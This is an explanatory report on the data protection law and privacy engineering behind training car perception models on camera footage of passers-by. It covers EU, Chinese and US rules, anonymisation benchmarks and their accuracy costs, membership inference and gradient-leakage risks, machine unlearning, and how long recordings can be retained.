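*EDPB Draft Guidelines on Connected Cars Focus on Data Protection by Design* (Zanfir-Fortuna and Colbert) explains that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, applies a separate rule, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, to connected cars. Under this rule, a company needs the user's consent to read data stored in the car, unless the data are strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. A company may therefore need the driver's consent to retrieve a clip from the car and a different justification for using footage of the people on the pavement.

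The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) recommends processing data inside the vehicle where possible and taking particular care with location data, biometric data and data that reveal offences such as speeding. Agence Europe's *Connected mobility, EDPB launches consultation on its guidelines* lists excessive collection, further processing without new consent and hacking among the risks the board identified. But the guidelines expressly exclude cameras that film public places, because national laws on this differ. The main European guidance on connected cars therefore does not cover the images that a perception model uses most, and carmakers have to rely on the board's general guidelines on video cameras.

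The purpose of a recording limits its later use. A clip saved to investigate a braking error may also be used to train the next model if the two purposes are compatible, but selling it to an insurer would be harder to justify. The carmaker should also collect no more than the purpose requires. If only six seconds from the front camera matter, the upload shrinks from 100 megabytes to less than 4 and leaves out most of the passers-by. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so the carmaker has to choose one for each purpose and be able to justify it.

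Informing passers-by is the hardest duty to fulfil. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about body cameras worn by ticket inspectors, that filming people counts as collecting data directly from them. The company must therefore inform them at the time of recording, and cannot use disproportionate effort as an excuse for not doing so. The court accepted information in layers, for example a short notice with details elsewhere. A test car can carry a sign with a camera symbol and a web address, but millions of customers' cars have no such sign.

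If a pedestrian asks for a copy of the recordings that show her, the carmaker might have to run face recognition on its whole archive to find them, which would intrude on everyone else in it. The GDPR does not require a company to identify people just to answer such requests, so her right to a copy may have little practical effect unless she can say where and when she was recorded.

Sending the clip to a labelling company outside Europe is a transfer, and so is letting an annotator there view it on a European server. Either is permitted if the European Commission has recognised the country's protection as adequate, or if the company uses standard contractual clauses and checks that local law does not undermine them.

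### The reform under way in Brussels

These rules may soon change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (Mondaq, *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late November 2026 (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026). The existing GDPR therefore still applies.

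The most important change for training is a new article on AI and legitimate interests. Member states still opposed it in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but by October their text included a version of it. The campaign group noyb, as reported in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, argues that companies that train or use AI would be presumed to have an overriding legitimate interest. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes it more mildly, as a clarification of the lawful bases with safeguards. If noyb is right, a carmaker would find it much easier to justify training on images of passers-by, who would keep the right to object.

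Accounts also differ on whether the definition of personal data would become narrower. The Paypers reports that it would, but Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the definition would stay and a new Article 25a would clarify when pseudonymised data count as personal. The same data could be personal for the carmaker and its processors, but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. This would change little for labelling, because the supplier is usually a processor. A university that receives blurred clips for research could benefit more.

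The EDPB takes a similar approach in its July 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation. Anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with them, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). A carmaker that keeps both the original and the blurred copy can match the two, so the copy remains personal data for that carmaker. The public consultation ended on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*.

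### China and the United States

China's trial provisions on automotive data security have been in effect since October 2021. They favour processing data in the vehicle and make not collecting it the default. If driving safety requires a car to film people outside it without their consent, the company must anonymise the images before they leave the car, for instance by deleting the frames or obscuring the faces. European law has no explicit rule about where blurring must happen.

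The Chinese provisions also class outside video with faces or number plates as "important data". Companies must store such data in China, pass a government security assessment before exporting it and report every year on how they handle it. Collecting precise positions and lidar scans of roads can also count as surveying, which requires a licence or a licensed partner. A foreign carmaker may therefore have to label clips and train models inside China. In April 2024 an industry association announced that 76 car models from six manufacturers, including Tesla, had met four data security requirements, one of which was to anonymise faces outside the car.

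The United States has no general federal data protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive practices, and several states have their own privacy laws. In its main case against a carmaker, the FTC accused General Motors of collecting and selling drivers' precise locations and driving behaviour without proper consent. The case does not concern camera images. The FTC's order, which became final in January 2026, bars the company from giving such data on drivers to consumer reporting agencies for five years. In March 2025 California's privacy agency fined Honda 632,500 dollars, partly for making it too difficult for people to refuse the sale of their data.

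These American cases protect customers more than passers-by, who can generally expect cars to film them in public. Transfers of vehicle data abroad have become a national security issue. Starting with model year 2027, a Commerce Department rule bans cars with certain Chinese or Russian connectivity or automated driving software, partly out of concern that foreign governments could obtain the data.

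### Keeping data in the car

The car can process the images itself and send only results, such as a count of how often the camera and radar disagreed in rain. A few bytes a day can show that disagreements have doubled, but not why. A trigger that uploads a clip only after a suspicious event is a compromise between sending only results and recording continuously.

Federated learning goes further and trains the model inside the cars. Each car calculates new weights from its own images and sends these instead of the images. A server then combines them:

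w = Σ_k (n_k / N) × w_k

Here w_k is a weight from car k, n_k is the number of images that car used and N is the total number of images across all cars. If one car used 300 images and produced a weight of 0.50, and another used 100 and produced 0.90, the new weight is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.60.

Federated learning is less suitable for perception than it sounds. Training a detector requires labels, and the car's only labels are the outputs of its own models. A detector with 50 million weights at two bytes each produces a 100-megabyte update, as large as the 20-second clip. Engineers cannot look at the images to see what went wrong. A car with manipulated images can also poison the shared model.

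The updates can also reveal private data. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that someone who sees an update calculated from a few images can sometimes rebuild those images. The attack becomes harder when the update is calculated from more images. Carmakers can also use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server read only the sum of many cars' updates.

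For clips that leave the car, access control is the easiest protection to add. Annotators who draw boxes around objects do not need to know the location or the vehicle's identity, or to be able to download the clip. A log of who opened which clip would have helped to trace the sharing at Tesla, though it would not have prevented it.

### How well anonymisation hides people

Software has to find a face or number plate before blurring it. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) compared their own tool, FM-Anonymize, with several others. They tested the tools on 300 annotated frames from their own recordings and on PP4AV, a public set of 3,203 driving images. An object counted as protected if the tool blurred at least 80% of its bounding box.

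| Tool | Faces, own recordings | Plates, own recordings | Faces, PP4AV | Plates, PP4AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoBlur | 42.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% | 13.0% |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 73.0% | 82.1% | 87.9% |
| FM-Anonymize | 97.1% | 93.4% | 97.8% | 95.5% |

The 80% rule strongly affects the face results. UrbanAnonymizer found 99.1% of the faces in PP4AV, more than FM-Anonymize, but blurred too little of many of them to count. The boxes in PP4AV enclose the whole head, which puts tools that blur only the face at a disadvantage, even though the researchers enlarged every tool's blurred areas to compensate. The plate results are more straightforward and show that the older tools often miss small plates.

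Even a system that catches 97.8% of faces will leave some visible in a video. At 30 frames per second, a pedestrian visible for three seconds appears in 90 frames. If misses were independent, her face would be hidden in all 90 only 13.5% of the time (0.978⁹⁰), and one sharp frame may be enough to recognise her. In practice, misses are concentrated on certain faces, so fewer people are exposed, but each in more frames. Most of the faces FM-Anonymize missed in PP4AV were less than 8 pixels wide, too small for most people to recognise.

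Buettner and colleagues also tried to match blurred faces to the originals using face recognition software. The software picked the right original for 37 of 1,136 faces in PP4AV, or 3.3%, while guessing would have matched about one correctly. Twenty of those matches came from 23 faces that the blurring tool had failed to blur. For this attack, detecting every face therefore matters more than blurring faces more heavily. The researchers did not test software that reverses blurring or recognises people by their clothes and surroundings.

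The method takes about three seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card. At 30 frames a second, the 20-second clip from eight cameras has 4,800 frames and would take four hours to process. A carmaker that processes 1,000 such clips a day would need about 167 cards running around the clock. The method is much too slow to run in the car, so a company that has to anonymise images before upload, as in China, needs a faster tool and has to check how many faces that tool misses.

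### What anonymisation costs the model

A car's cameras capture real faces on the road, so the useful test is to train a model on anonymised images and evaluate it on originals. *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (Hukkelås and Lindseth, 2023) applies this test to Mask R-CNN, a model that outlines each object. The table gives the model's average precision for people, a score out of 100 averaged over several thresholds for overlap with the annotated outline.

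| Training images | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Faces blurred | 34.9 | 31.7 |
| Faces replaced with artificial ones | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| Whole bodies blurred | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Whole bodies replaced with artificial ones | 20.3 | 12.8 |

Blurring faces in the training images made almost no difference. But a model trained on blurred bodies could hardly detect real people, presumably because it had learned to look for blurred shapes. Replacing bodies with artificial ones did less damage, though detection still fell by 15 to 19 points. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) used a newer image generator and found no loss in detecting people, so the loss may depend on how realistic the artificial people are.

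One reason for the good result with faces is that few people were affected. The software found a face on 25% of the people in the Cityscapes training images and on only 7% of those in BDD100K. The others were too far away or facing elsewhere. In COCO, a collection of everyday photos, it found a face on 64% of the people, and blurring lowered the score for locating body joints from 65.2 to 53.5. Using artificial faces instead lowered it to 60.6. Locating joints is a different task from outlining people, so the number of faces is not the only possible explanation for the worse result.

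Other tests gave similar results for detection. For *R-LiViT* (2025), a dataset from roadside sensors, researchers trained three detectors on original and anonymised images. The scores for people changed from 37.65 to 37.55, from 34.59 to 34.67 and from 31.88 to 31.29, differences no larger than the variation between training runs. Two detectors also showed no statistically significant loss on the *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023), which was recorded from cars. Results for outlining are less consistent. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) cites an earlier Cityscapes study in which blurring and cropping significantly worsened the results for people, and reports conflicting findings on whether larger models are less affected.

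Blurring does more harm when software needs details of the head, for example to estimate whether a pedestrian has seen the car. Buettner and colleagues ran a pose model on PP4AV images before and after anonymisation. For points on the head, such as eyes and ears, agreement between the two sets of results was only 11.7 out of 100 with blurring, compared with 54.2 with artificial heads. But the artificial heads made people slightly easier to re-identify, at 6.4% instead of 3.3%. A carmaker could blur faces for an ordinary pedestrian detector and use artificial ones for models that predict what people will do. None of these experiments measured the effect on rare failures, which an average over thousands of people can hide.

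### What a trained model can reveal

The finished model contains weights, not images, but some information about the training data can remain in them. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular image was in the training set. Models tend to make smaller errors on images they have trained on, so the simplest version of the attack is a threshold:

guess "in the training set" if L(f(x), y) < τ

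L is the model's error on image x with the correct labels y, and τ is the threshold. He, Rahimian and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this type on models that label every pixel of a street scene in *Segmentations-Leak* (2020), and Park and Kang demonstrated them on object detectors in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models* (2020). Both studies used research models, and there appears to be no published attack on a production car's perception model.

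In practice, the attack is less worrying for a pedestrian than for a hospital patient. The attacker must already have the image, or one very like it, and learns only that a carmaker trained on it. Training recordings are also hard to identify when they are a small share of the total. If a carmaker trained on 0.1% of its recordings, and the attack recognises half of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about 5% of the recordings it flags were used in training.

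Reconstruction, in which an attacker recovers training images from the model, would be far more serious. Researchers have recovered recognisable faces from face recognition models and near-copies of training photos from image generators. The evidence that reconstruction works on ordinary perception models is weak. A detector gives every pedestrian the same label, rather than having a separate output for each person as a face recognition model does, so an attacker has much less to recover about any one pedestrian. Federated updates are a more realistic target because each one may come from a handful of images.

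### What deletion means after training

If the pedestrian objects successfully and the carmaker deletes her clip, the model's weights do not change. Her image was one of perhaps a million, so its effect on the weights is tiny, but that effect is not stored in a separate file that an engineer could delete. The effect ends when the company trains a new model from scratch without the clip and installs that model in every car. If the company continues training from the old weights, some of the effect can persist.

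Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of deleted data with less computation than retraining the whole model. One method splits the training data into 20 parts and trains a separate model on each. After a deletion, the company retrains only the affected model, which takes about 5% of the computation of full retraining. However, the car has to run all 20 models and combine their outputs by vote, and few vehicles have the computing power to do this. Each model has also learned from much less data.

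The law does not always require retraining. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. For a pedestrian detector, the weak evidence that training data can be reconstructed supports a finding of anonymity, but the carmaker would have to document its own tests. A policy adviser at the digital rights organisation EDRi told Euronews (2024) that the opinion gives national authorities broad discretion and could lead to inconsistent enforcement. American regulators have sometimes gone further. In 2021 the FTC ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

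If a deleted clip was in the regression tests, the carmaker also loses a case it used to check that the error was still fixed.

### Keeping enough to find rare failures

A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 30 km a day covers 90 million kilometres in 30 days. If a failure occurs once per 10 million kilometres and the triggers always catch it, a 30-day archive holds about nine examples and a one-year archive holds about 110. If the failure occurs only in snow, the 30-day archive holds none in July. But if each car uploads one clip a day, the one-year archive contains 36.5 million clips, and nearly all of the people in them have nothing to do with any failure.

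| Approach | What engineers can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all originals after a few weeks | Investigate recent events | Seasonal failures disappear from the archive |
| Keep blurred copies for longer | Search old clips for similar failures | Missed faces and lost head directions |
| Send a new trigger to the cars | Look for a newly discovered failure without an archive | It finds only future events |
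| Rebuild the scene in a simulator | Repeat the test without the recording | The model may not make the same error on simulated images |

Combining the first three seems the most defensible. Suppose annotators review 1,000 of each day's 100,000 clips and confirm 20 failures. The carmaker could keep those 20 originals under strict access control until the corrected model has passed its tests, keep blurred copies of the other 980, and delete everything else after 30 days. After a year it would hold at most 7,300 originals of confirmed failures plus one month of recent clips, instead of 36.5 million clips. Blurring faces barely affects the detection of people, so the blurred copies would remain useful for both training and searching.

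The blurring software is also a perception model, so darkness or an unusual posture may cause it to miss the same pedestrian that the car's model missed. The clips engineers most need to keep, those in which the car's model missed someone, are therefore more likely than others to contain an unblurred person. An annotator who adds the missing box around a pedestrian can mark her face for blurring in the same step.
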